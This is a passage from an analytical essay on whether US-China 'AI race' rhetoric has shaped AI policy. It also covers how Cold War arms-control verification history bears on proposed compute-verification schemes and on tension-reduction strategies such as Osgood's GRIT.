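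The order would have created a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government early access to their most capable models, so that it could find and fix weaknesses in important software before criminals or foreign states exploited them. David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI czar, called Trump that morning. He reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that the voluntary scheme would become a licensing system and give China the lead. Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against signing, according to *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

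Other explanations for the postponement were circulating at the time. Some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said several chief executives could not attend the ceremony. A source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein said Trump "just hates regulation". Trump's own explanation was about China, but he might well have given it even if he disliked the order for another reason.

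Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June, twelve days later and without a ceremony. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked May draft. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the main difference is that the draft had allowed up to 90 days. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

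So the race argument seems to have led to the loss of twelve days and perhaps of sixty days of optional review. Even the loss of the sixty days may have had another cause, since some in the industry had been pushing for a 14-day limit, and companies can dislike waiting for reasons unrelated to China. Such a review also delays a model's release more than its development, because the developer can keep training the next one in the meantime.

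The argument lost this time because officials faced a specific danger from AI hacking, and a lead over China would not protect banks and hospitals from it. In April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model that was very good at finding security flaws. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of Wall Street banks to warn them.

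### Chips and military spending

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China. The Cairo Review traces how officials' early concern about misuse of AI in general became a concern about what China might do if it reached AGI first. Transformer reports that the policy came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance.

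Washington would probably have restricted some chips without that belief. It had already cut off Huawei in 2019 over security concerns, and it justified the 2022 rules by pointing to Chinese weapons and surveillance. The race argument seems to have made the controls broader. A month before they came out, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. If Washington had worried only about Chinese missiles, it could have restricted sales to military buyers and left most of the market alone.

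Chip controls directly slow China's AI without speeding up America's, so they slow the race overall, at least for a while. They could speed it up later by provoking China. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which a cornered China looks for leverage over the United States, possibly around Taiwan. However, China's drive to make its own chips is older than the controls. Beijing set up its first national chip fund in 2014, so the controls can explain only why it has tried harder since they were imposed.

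An effect of race language is hardest to identify in military AI budgets. Transformer reports that Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Both companies have used the language of an AI war, but contract totals do not show what the Pentagon would have bought without it. Armed forces want AI for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. Project Maven, one of the Pentagon's first large AI projects, began in 2017 to search drone footage in the fight against Islamic State. But the memo that set it up, by Robert Work, who later became vice chair of the national AI commission, also mentioned keeping an advantage over increasingly capable competitors.

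Race language probably does more to help the military get money from Congress than to shape how the military uses the money. An analyst could test this by comparing what the armed services requested with what Congress gave them in years when talk of a race with China was common and years when it was rare. The cost of ongoing wars would make the comparison difficult.

### What race language does to public opinion

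Perhaps race language works more slowly, by persuading voters that safety is a luxury. The best experiment on this dates from 2018, when researchers at the Center for the Governance of AI, then based at Oxford, gave Americans one of three short news articles or none. One article quoted a senior national security official and said that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk on the danger that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war. The third quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

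GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that neither the call to stay ahead of China nor the appeal to common humanity had a clear effect on people's views. Only the warning about war changed opinion. It reduced support for more US investment in military AI by 27%, but did not clearly increase support for cooperation with China. Overall, people weakly favoured both military investment and cooperation, and the correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so most did not see them as alternatives.

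The experiment cannot show that race language doesn't work on the public, because everyone in it, including the people who read no article, first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. The nationalist article only added to that message. A better test would include a group that heard nothing about a race.

More recent polls show that many Americans believe China is winning. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% said China was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. American models were in fact several months ahead. Americans already leaned toward this mistake in 2018, when 52% rated China's AI research as above average or the best in the world and 46% said the same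 of American research.

Pew's results suggest that wanting to win the race has more to do with party and general outlook than with beliefs about who is winning. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say that China was ahead, by 43% to 30%, but 34% of Democrats thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, compared with 54% of Republicans. Women were also more likely than men to think China was ahead and less likely to think leading very important. If fear of falling behind made people want to race, we would expect the opposite. These are averages for whole groups, though, and individuals within them may follow a different pattern.

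Voters also choose safety when pollsters ask them to choose between it and a lead over China. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters in April whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if that might give China the lead. Most did, and more Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them. A survey a year earlier got a similar result, but most voters in it also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. In a 2024 poll published by TIME, 75% of voters in both parties preferred a careful approach, but the sponsor was a group that campaigns for caution, and the question described the careful option as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists.

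People can easily give up a lead in a survey because their answers have no consequences, and a real report that China had overtaken America might change those answers. But so far the race argument does not seem to have won over the public, so its influence has to come through the few people who can stop a bill or an order. Sacks needed to persuade only the president. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that in the same week, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters were asking for *mandatory* testing of advanced models.

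### Would the pace have been the same anyway?

American companies would be racing one another even if China had no AI industry. The best Chinese models are probably six to nine months behind, so an American company's nearest competitor is usually another American company. Abraham and colleagues describe several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers. They mention that Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, pushed its AI staff toward 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Competition for customers, investors and scarce engineers also gives companies a reason to hurry that is unrelated to China.

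The objection that commercial rivalry already drives the race is strong against the claim that race language makes companies work faster, but weaker against the claim that it removes things that would slow them down. A company that faces fierce competition at home may find it hard to be careful alone, and the usual remedy is a rule that binds all its competitors too. Politicians can use the race with China to argue against such rules. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI. When the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower frontier development in September 2026, Trump played down the idea and stressed the American lead over China. A joint slowdown would have been difficult in any case, but commercial rivalry cannot explain why a government would discourage it.

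American chip sales to China are also hard to reconcile with an all-out race. Before it allowed the H200 sales, the administration had already moved to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15% of the revenue. Amodei called such sales "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay controlled but saw an opportunity to spread American technology. In June 2026 an article republished by the Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported that the administration was keeping strict controls on advanced chips but avoiding the blanket bans of the Biden years. Two days before the event the article covered, Bessent had said that China surpassing the United States was AI's "biggest risk".

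In the trust dilemma, a government that valued defeat at −4 would not sell its rival the means to win. The sales suggest that officials, whatever they say in speeches, see defeat as closer to 0, a loss of markets and prestige. That is mildly good news about their beliefs, and it limits how much the language can be driving their own policy. The language could still do harm, because China also hears the speeches and may give them more weight than a sales licence that Washington can withdraw.

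Scholars have usually assumed, without showing it, that enemy images lead to arms races. Wohlstetter's check of American missile forecasts and the 2019 survey of Israelis about Iran both gave reasons to doubt this. Arms programs can also lead to enemy images, since a government that has decided to build a weapon needs an enemy to justify the cost.

Those doubts apply to AI as well. The cases support the modest claim that race language has delayed or weakened some American safeguards by giving their opponents an argument that a few officials take seriously. The postponed order is good evidence for this, SB 1047 is poor evidence, and the moratorium shows that the argument can fail badly. None of the cases shows that any company trained a model sooner because of what a politician said about China.

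The effect on China could be larger, since the study of official documents from both countries found that hostile American statements tended to precede hostile Chinese ones. But after several years of loud American talk about a race, Chinese companies have not pooled their chips and the government has given no sign of an emergency programme. Either the talk matters less than the trust dilemma suggests, or Chinese officials have been watching American actions, including chip sales to China, more closely than American statements.

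## Do enemy images make verified agreements harder?

Neither Washington nor Beijing behaves as if it were in an all-out race, so both might gain from an agreement to limit the most dangerous kinds of AI. Neither would take the other's word that it was complying. Verification, or checking that each side complies, is supposed to make up for this lack of trust. But a government that distrusts its rival enough to demand inspections usually also distrusts the rival's inspectors and does not want to let them in.

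### Transparency and security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the security risks of monitoring have prevented most of the arms agreements that states could have made. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that each side is complying, but it may also reveal things that would help an attacker, such as where the weapons are and how well they are protected. If no amount of monitoring can reassure one side without endangering the other, both governments will keep arming even though both would prefer a deal. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the failures they studied account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

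One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. The United Nations sent inspectors to find Iraq's banned weapons, and American intelligence services used the inspections as cover to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, the United States and Britain bombed targets in Iraq that included the security units around Saddam Hussein. Iraqi officials had correctly complained for years that some of the inspectors were spies.

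Nobody in this theory has to misperceive anything. Two governments with perfectly accurate pictures of each other could face the same trade-off. But an enemy image can make it much worse, and a simple calculation shows how. Suppose that each inspection has a 10% chance of catching a cheat. With $n$ inspections a year, the chance of catching one is

$$1 - 0.9^n$$

A government that would be satisfied with a 50% chance of catching a cheat needs seven inspections. Suppose its rival will accept up to ten before it worries about what the inspectors are learning. The two could then agree on any number from seven to ten. Now suppose each side comes to see the other as an enemy. The first wants an 80% chance, which takes sixteen inspections. The second will accept only four, because it is convinced that the inspectors are choosing targets for bombers. They are now twelve inspections apart, although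 neither the weapons nor the inspectors have changed.

Better instruments can close the gap even if the suspicious government remains just as suspicious. If each inspection had a 35% chance of catching a cheat, four would be enough to reach that government's 80% threshold.

An enemy image also weakens inspections after they have started, because it affects what people conclude when inspectors find nothing. Suppose an official is 80% sure that a rival is cheating, and an inspection clears an honest state 95% of the time. If the official thinks the inspection would also catch 80% of cheats, a clean result should lower the official's suspicion to about 46%. If the official thinks a clever enemy could fool the inspectors 90% of the time, the same result should lower it only to about 79%. Such distrust is sometimes justified, as it was in the 1970s and 1980s, when Soviet biologists secretly worked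 on banned weapons.

### Counting inspections in 1963

From the late 1950s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on all nuclear tests. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake on the instruments of the time. The Americans wanted to send teams to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. In December 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year. The Americans had asked for twenty in 1960 and had since reduced that to between eight and ten. Early in 1963 they went down to seven, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

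Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately told the Soviets that about three inspections would be enough, which Dean denied. Khrushchev had persuaded his colleagues to accept that number, and felt that the Americans had then tricked him. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators thought that even seven inspections would let the Soviets cheat. Both leaders had to answer to people at home who expected the worst of the other side.

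Four more inspections a year probably would not have mattered much to anyone's security. If there were fifty suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose among them at random, three inspections would have a 6% chance of reaching a single secret test, and seven a 14% chance. Inspectors would have chosen better than that, but how much better depended on how large an area they could search and whether they could drill. The two sides had not settled those questions when they deadlocked over the number of inspections. Khrushchev saw the inspections mainly as an opportunity for espionage, and he had reason to be sensitive, since the Soviet Union had far fewer missiles than he had claimed.

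In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each could detect the others' explosions with its own equipment. The treaty allowed underground tests, and the superpowers moved their testing underground. The Soviet Union kept testing until 1990 and the United States until 1992. So distrust did not prevent an agreement, but it limited the agreement to tests that each side could check without inspectors.

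### Scientists with seismographs

The deadlock over test inspections began to loosen in 1986, partly because the Natural Resources Defense Council, a private American environmental group, made an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. That July, American scientists set up seismographs in Kazakhstan, within a few hundred kilometres of the main Soviet test site. Mikhail Gorbachev had by then unilaterally stopped Soviet testing. When the Soviets resumed the following year, they had the Americans switch off the instruments during tests, so the stations never monitored a Soviet test, which was their ostensible purpose.

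The scientists still learned how well the hard rock of Kazakhstan carries vibrations, which helps distant observers estimate the size of an explosion. The Reagan administration had said the Soviets were probably breaking a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests, and the strength of that accusation depended on assumptions about the rock. The project also set a precedent, since the Soviet military had let foreigners with instruments live near a secret site and had come to no harm.

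In 1988 the two governments went further and each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues credit this Joint Verification Experiment with helping arms control to progress (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). In 1990 both countries ratified the 150-kiloton limit they had signed in 1974.

A seismograph measures little besides vibrations. Inspectors can use it to detect a nuclear test without learning how the bomb works, which is why it could succeed where visiting teams had not. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory, protected the hosts differently. As Bucknall and colleagues describe, a host country could inspect the foreign aircraft beforehand to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or could provide the aircraft itself. President Eisenhower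 had proposed such flights in 1955, but Khrushchev rejected them as spying.

### What inspectors did under the INF Treaty

In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while the other side's inspectors watched. Each could visit the other's declared sites at a few hours' notice, at first up to twenty times a year. For thirteen years American inspectors lived beside the gates of a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah.

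The US government had long assumed that Moscow would refuse intrusive inspections, and early in 1987 it proposed inspections almost anywhere and at any time. When the Soviets proved willing to discuss this, American intelligence agencies, the armed forces and defence companies realized that Soviet inspectors would be able to enter their buildings too. By August the administration had retreated to a narrower plan. Frank Carlucci, Reagan's national security adviser, admitted that verification looked more difficult when Americans thought about applying it to themselves. The administration had probably demanded so much partly because it expected the Soviets to refuse.

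The two sides still quarrelled over inspections under the INF Treaty. The Soviets went on making a legal long-range missile at Votkinsk that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors had the right to X-ray missiles as they left the plant. In 1990, during a dispute over the X-ray equipment, the Soviets sent several out without X-rays. The governments settled the dispute and the treaty survived. Inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States first publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with a banned cruise missile, and the treaty collapsed over the issue in 2019.

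The INF Treaty is the best evidence that hostile governments can verify an agreement. But Reagan's and Gorbachev's images of each other were changing by 1987, so it is hard to say how much the inspections contributed to its success. The treaty's terms also made inspection easier. It banned the missiles entirely, so finding even one would prove a violation. The missiles were large and made in a few known factories, and inspectors who saw them before they were destroyed learned little that would help in a war.

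### Three accusations of cheating

In September 1981 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of spraying fungal poisons on people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Refugees had described a "yellow rain" that made them ill, and an American laboratory had found the poisons on leaves from the region. Such attacks would have broken two treaties, the 1925 ban on using chemical and biological weapons in war and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans making and stockpiling biological weapons.

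The biologist Matthew Meselson and several colleagues found that the yellow spots were bee droppings, made up mostly of pollen grains with their insides digested away. Asian honeybees leave their nests together to defecate, and the droppings can fall on a village like light rain. Some American government scientists instead said the Soviets had added the pollen to make the poison easier to inhale. Other laboratories mostly failed to find the poisons, and interviewers who went back to the refugees heard inconsistent accounts. The US government never withdrew the charge and a few researchers still defend it, but most scientists who have studied the case reject it. The claim that the Soviets added the pollen shows how a fixed belief absorbs contrary evidence, because it treated a finding that should have ended the accusation as a Soviet trick.

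The accusation about a radar was much better supported. In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar that the Soviets were building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against missiles and allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. This one stood hundreds of kilometres inside the border and faced across Siberia. The Soviet government said it was for tracking satellites. In 1987 it let three American congressmen and some scientists inspect and photograph the site, and in October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty.

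Hawks in Washington were right about the violation but probably wrong about the reason. They feared that the radar would guide a nationwide defence, which might make a Soviet first strike thinkable. The visitors in 1987 thought it poorly suited to that, and according to later Soviet accounts the site was chosen to save money, because a legal location in the far north would have cost much more. The violation was deliberate, but it wasn't preparation for war. That distinction may not matter for a treaty, and officials who dismissed the charge as Cold War hysteria were wrong.

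The worst cheating was the hardest to detect. It violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. Soon after signing the treaty, the Soviet Union expanded its secret programme to make weapons from anthrax, smallpox and plague, under the cover of a civilian organization called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. American officials suspected the truth about the accident, but they did not suspect the size of the programme until a senior Soviet scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Meselson, who had been right about the bees, at first found the meat explanation plausible, but in the 1990s he led the study that disproved it.

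Enemy images also contributed to this violation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed America's 1969 renunciation of biological weapons was a trick and that the United States must have a secret programme like theirs. Alibek visited American sites in December 1991, found no such programme, and soon emigrated. The Soviets cheated partly because they assumed the Americans were cheating, and the treaty gave them no way to check.

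Inspections might have changed that, but biological facilities are hard to inspect. The same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon, and much of the equipment belongs to companies with valuable secrets. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the convention. Its negotiators argued that the plan would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

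Across these cases, suspicion was a poor guide to where the cheating was. Washington's most prominent accusation was about a substance that turned out to be bee droppings, while it underestimated the largest programme. Satellites exposed the radar and a defector exposed Biopreparat, and neither discovery depended on beliefs about Soviet character. This strengthens the case for verification, but the Soviet Union did cheat on a large scale for almost twenty years, so the fear of cheating is not irrational.

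### How could anyone check an AI agreement?

AI is more like biology than like missiles, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions, and companies own most of the equipment. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest for technologies of this type. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and close inspection exposes much more than weapons when both uses run through the same industry.

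Most proposals start with the specialized chips that the largest models need. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last in a series of reports for a British government research agency, describes a registry of the factories that make these chips, the chips themselves and the data centres that hold them. If the registry accounts for nearly every chip, nobody can assemble a large secret data centre, which would address the suspicion that the rival is hiding a project. But a state that was falling behind could use a complete list of data centres to choose targets for sabotage or attack. Chinese officials might also expect Washington to use the registry to track down smuggled chips and tighten its export controls. The registry would also need an accurate starting count, including chips that Chinese companies bought illegally and have good reason not to declare.

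Inspectors could then visit the registered sites, but they couldn't tell what the chips were doing by looking at them. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit (2023) suggested having the chips keep records. At random moments, each chip would store a digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, a short code that would come out differently if the model were even slightly different. The developer would later give inspectors an account of the training run. Inspectors would rerun parts of it on a computer both sides trusted and check that the fingerprints matched.

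This would make it hard to lie about what a known data centre had trained, but it would also expose the developer's most valuable secrets, including the model itself, to the inspectors' computer. Anybody who copied those secrets could quickly catch up. An American laboratory would see the inspection as a chance for China to steal its work, and a Chinese one would worry about what Americans might learn. The Reagan administration had a similar fear in 1987, but an AI model is much easier to steal than a missile.

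The most ambitious idea is to build the check into the chip. Aarne and Petrie's version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, adds a small processor that can report what the chip has done and block certain uses, such as joining a training run above an agreed size. This addresses the suspicion that a rival will comply while inspectors are present and cheat once they leave.

The extra processor provokes fear of a hidden "kill switch". Aarne and Petrie warn that deliberate flaws in it might allow one group of countries to restrict another's chips. They also point to long-standing speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. China has already raised this kind of concern. In July 2025, while members of Congress were proposing to require location tracking in exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible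 "backdoors" in a chip it sold in China. Nvidia denied that there were any.

Aarne and Petrie offer several remedies. The two sides could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other, or each could make its own processor and have the device lock itself if the two disagreed. That way, each country could trust the chip without trusting the other's part of it, at a cost of perhaps 10% of the chip's price instead of 5%. To guard against tampering in the factory, they would also have one finished device in every thousand taken apart and examined. If someone slipped $n$ compromised chips into production, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

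$$1 - 0.999^n$$

| Compromised chips | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Sampling would therefore almost certainly expose a plot to fill a secret data centre with altered chips, since that would take thousands of them. It would almost never catch someone trying to steal a finished model, which Aarne and Petrie note might require compromising only one device.

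In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) propose combining built-in chip features with separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and with methods that rely on people, such as protecting whistleblowers. Separate devices help because each country can make and inspect its own. Whistleblowers are the best way to uncover a secret program like Biopreparat, which was exposed by a scientist and not by instruments, but they look much like spies to the government whose secrets they reveal. Baker and colleagues think the combination could work, but that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested.

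| Proposal | Suspicion it answers | Suspicion it provokes |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | The rival has a secret data centre | The list will guide sabotage or sanctions |
| Data-centre inspection | The rival is lying about what it trains | Inspectors will steal models and customers' data |
| Guarantees built into chips | The rival will cheat between inspections | The chip contains a backdoor or a kill switch |
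| Separate monitoring devices | The chips' own reports are false | The device is a listening post |
| Whistleblower protection | The rival has a project that no instrument can see | Foreign agents are recruiting our scientists |

All of these work best on very large projects. Limits on computing power also go out of date, as Aarne and Petrie accept when they recommend renegotiating the thresholds. Inspectors enforcing a limit just below the size of Grok 3 would have allowed Kimi K2 Thinking, although it outscored Grok 3.

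Rivals can jointly develop verification tools more easily than they can use them. Bucknall and colleagues asked which kinds of AI safety research rivals could safely do together, given the risks of making everyone's AI more capable, helping a rival catch up, leaking secrets or letting the other side plant a backdoor. They found verification among the most suitable areas. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. The designs did not reveal how to build a warhead, and both countries were safer if neither had a nuclear accident.

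### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies were already asking governments for common rules. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a sequence of steps to the UN Security Council that week. Countries would start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system.

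The two governments did something close to the last step but left out verification. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, to meet next in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and announced that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese list still has "AI Dialogue". Nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

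Trump and Xi also described their shared position differently. On the morning of the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took Xi's remark as a sign that he was open to some limits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that they had discussed superintelligence but did not define the term. On the same trip he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These positions are compatible if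 Trump will accept a deal with Beijing but not one with the whole United Nations, though no such deal has been made public.

The main dispute is about weapons. The day after Trump and Xi met, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. In the same interview, he described a narrower promise, that nobody would launch a *major* military operation without a human being involved. Both statements appear in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

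China's silence does not prove that Bessent was wrong. Chinese officials may have thought the point too vague to record, or Bessent may have mistaken a general remark about human control for a promise about weapons. A clearer precedent is from November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in their written accounts. When only one side reports a promise, the other can later deny having made it, and officials who already expect bad faith would see the denial as proof of it.

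None of this includes verification. The promise to keep humans in charge of military AI would be the hardest to verify, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. A drone that waits for a human to approve each strike looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to read the weapon's code, which might also show how to defeat the weapon. The dialogue and the incident channel need no inspectors, because neither side gives anything up if the other fails to use them honestly.

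Race language has not kept the two governments from meeting. In September Trump told reporters that "Whoever wins with AI wins", as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) recounts, and two weeks later he agreed to the dialogue. Bessent told CNBC that the promise about human control had nothing to do with the competition, and in the same interview called for American laboratories to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, describe two countries that are not ready to slow down but have plenty to talk about, and events since September fit that description.

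Enemy language can still do harm. Everything agreed so far is safe to sign with an enemy, but an agreement that limited training would require officials on each side to defend the risk that the other might cheat and get ahead. A public used to hearing about enemies, or a Senate that needs a two-thirds vote to approve a treaty, would then become an obstacle. As the trust dilemma showed, officials who see second place as a catastrophe also need much more confidence in their rival before restraint looks sensible.

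A country may also reject an agreement for reasons other than distrust. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that Beijing will refuse any deal to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten to throttle China in order to get a mutual deal. The INF Treaty left the United States and the Soviet Union with no missiles of the banned kind, but a freeze on AI in late 2026 would preserve an American lead of six to nine months. China could therefore reject a freeze even if verification were perfect.

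The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War hotline, the direct line between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed to the hotline in June 1963, weeks before they gave up on test-ban inspections, and their first treaty with regular inspections inside both countries came 24 years later.

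## How have enemy images been softened before?

The United States and the Soviet Union made a series of friendly moves in the summer of 1963, including the hotline agreement in June, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. The psychologist Charles Osgood had published a plan in 1962 for deliberately creating this kind of thaw. Scholars have looked to two Cold War episodes and many experiments for evidence that it works.

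### Osgood's plan

Osgood saw an arms race as a series of threats, each provoking the next, and wanted to reverse the process. One side would make a series of friendly moves that pressed the other to respond in kind. Osgood set out this plan, which he called Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction (GRIT), in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), a magazine from Portland, Oregon, quotes most of the ground rules. The plan works roughly as follows:

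1. Announce publicly that you are starting a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and describe each step before you take it.
2. Take the step on schedule, whatever else has happened in the meantime. It should be small enough that you would still be safe if the rival took advantage of it.
3. Invite the rival to respond in some form, but don't make the step depend on a response.
4. Keep enough nuclear and conventional forces to retaliate. If the rival encroaches somewhere, resist there and carry on with the friendly steps elsewhere.
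5. Continue for a long time even without an answer, and vary the field, from science to trade to disarmament.
6. If the rival does respond, take a larger and riskier step.

Much of this makes sense as a way to persuade a rival that expects bad faith. When the Soviets cut their army in 1956, Dulles could treat the cut as an isolated event. That would have been harder if Moscow had announced it months earlier as the third step in a series and then taken a fourth. Jervis thought people could explain away awkward evidence more easily when it arrived in pieces, and a public plan shows how the pieces are connected.

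Advocates of such gestures disagreed about how much to ask for in return. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965) accepts an initiative as genuine only if no demand for a reply comes before or after it. Osgood wanted to invite a reply explicitly, but not to demand one. A report of Osgood's October 1961 talk to Tocsin, a student peace group at Harvard, gives examples of possible steps (*Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit*, 1961). The United States could close some foreign bases, or make its early-warning system work in both directions so that the Soviets could see that no American attack was coming.

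The hard part is choosing the size of the step. In the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Matthew Bunn of Harvard describes steps that are small and reversible enough to be safe, but "large and indisputable enough" to convince the adversary that something has changed. Such steps may not always exist.

The psychologist Svenn Lindskold tested parts of GRIT in the laboratory during much of the 1970s and 1980s. The participants, mostly students, usually played many rounds of a prisoner's dilemma for points against a programmed opponent. After a period of hostility, the opponent announced that it would cooperate, then did. Participants cooperated more with this opponent than with one that played tit for tat, copying their last move. A GRIT player breaks the cycle of hostility that continues when both players copy each other.

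One experiment in this line of research tested whether it helps to be tough before offering cooperation. When a participant imposed a penalty, the opponent responded with an equal penalty, a 5-point penalty, a 20-point penalty or none, and then began to make honest promises of cooperation. Participants whose penalty the opponent had matched exactly cooperated more at first than those who had received 5 or 20 points, but the difference soon faded, probably because the opponent never retaliated when participants exploited its promises. An opponent that had not answered the penalty did about as well as one that had matched it. The results give some support to Osgood's advice to keep the ability to retaliate, but little evidence that a show of strength has to come first.

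Lindskold's participants faced an opponent that really did mean to cooperate, and they had no allies, generals or voters to answer to.

### The summer of 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech to graduating students at American University in Washington (*American University Commencement*, 1963), President Kennedy quoted a Soviet military text which claimed that American "imperialists" were preparing a preventive war. He called such claims baseless, then warned Americans not to fall into the same trap by seeing only "a distorted and desperate view of the other side". He praised Russian achievements and recalled the 20 million or more Soviet citizens who had died in the Second World War, though he also called communism "profoundly repugnant" and blamed it for most of the world's tension. He announced that talks on a test ban would soon begin in Moscow, and that the United States would not test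 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

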